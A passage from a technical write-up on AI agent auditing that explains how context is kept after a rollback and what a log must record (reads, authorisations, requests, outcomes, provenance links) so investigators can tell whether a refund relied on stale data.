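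The agent's context can also become stale after a rollback, because it still describes files and database entries that no longer exist. Erasing that context would make the agent likely to repeat the failed attempt, so Planarian keeps it and adds a description of the restored state and of what went wrong.

### What a log must hold

To find out later whether an action relied on stale facts, investigators need more than a list of successful tool calls. For an 80 GBP refund, the log should hold:

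- *What the agent read*, including the order's value and version, the time, and whether it came from the original database or a copy.
- *What permitted the refund*, including the version of the rules and the exact action that any approval covered.
- *What the agent sent*, including the full request, its idempotency key, the time of commit and the payment system's reply.
- *What happened next*, including the check of the result and any attempt to reverse it.

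Suppose the log shows that the agent read version 11 of the order at 10:00 and sent the payment at 10:05. If the order's history shows that another worker's refund created version 12 at 10:03, the agent paid based on outdated information. Investigators can establish this only if the order system keeps its history too.

The log also needs links between these entries. Cordon adds them as the agent works, for example when text from a file goes into a summary and the summary goes into a message. It doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its reasons. Ding and colleagues say outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them, so the log should include any memory or summary the agent used.

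Even good links can't prove what influenced a model. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tools, because anything in its context might have affected the decision. Investigators can then compare each fact the agent could have relied on with the authoritative state at the time of the commit. The record won't include facts the agent should have read but didn't, so to find those, investigators also need a list of the premises the action required.
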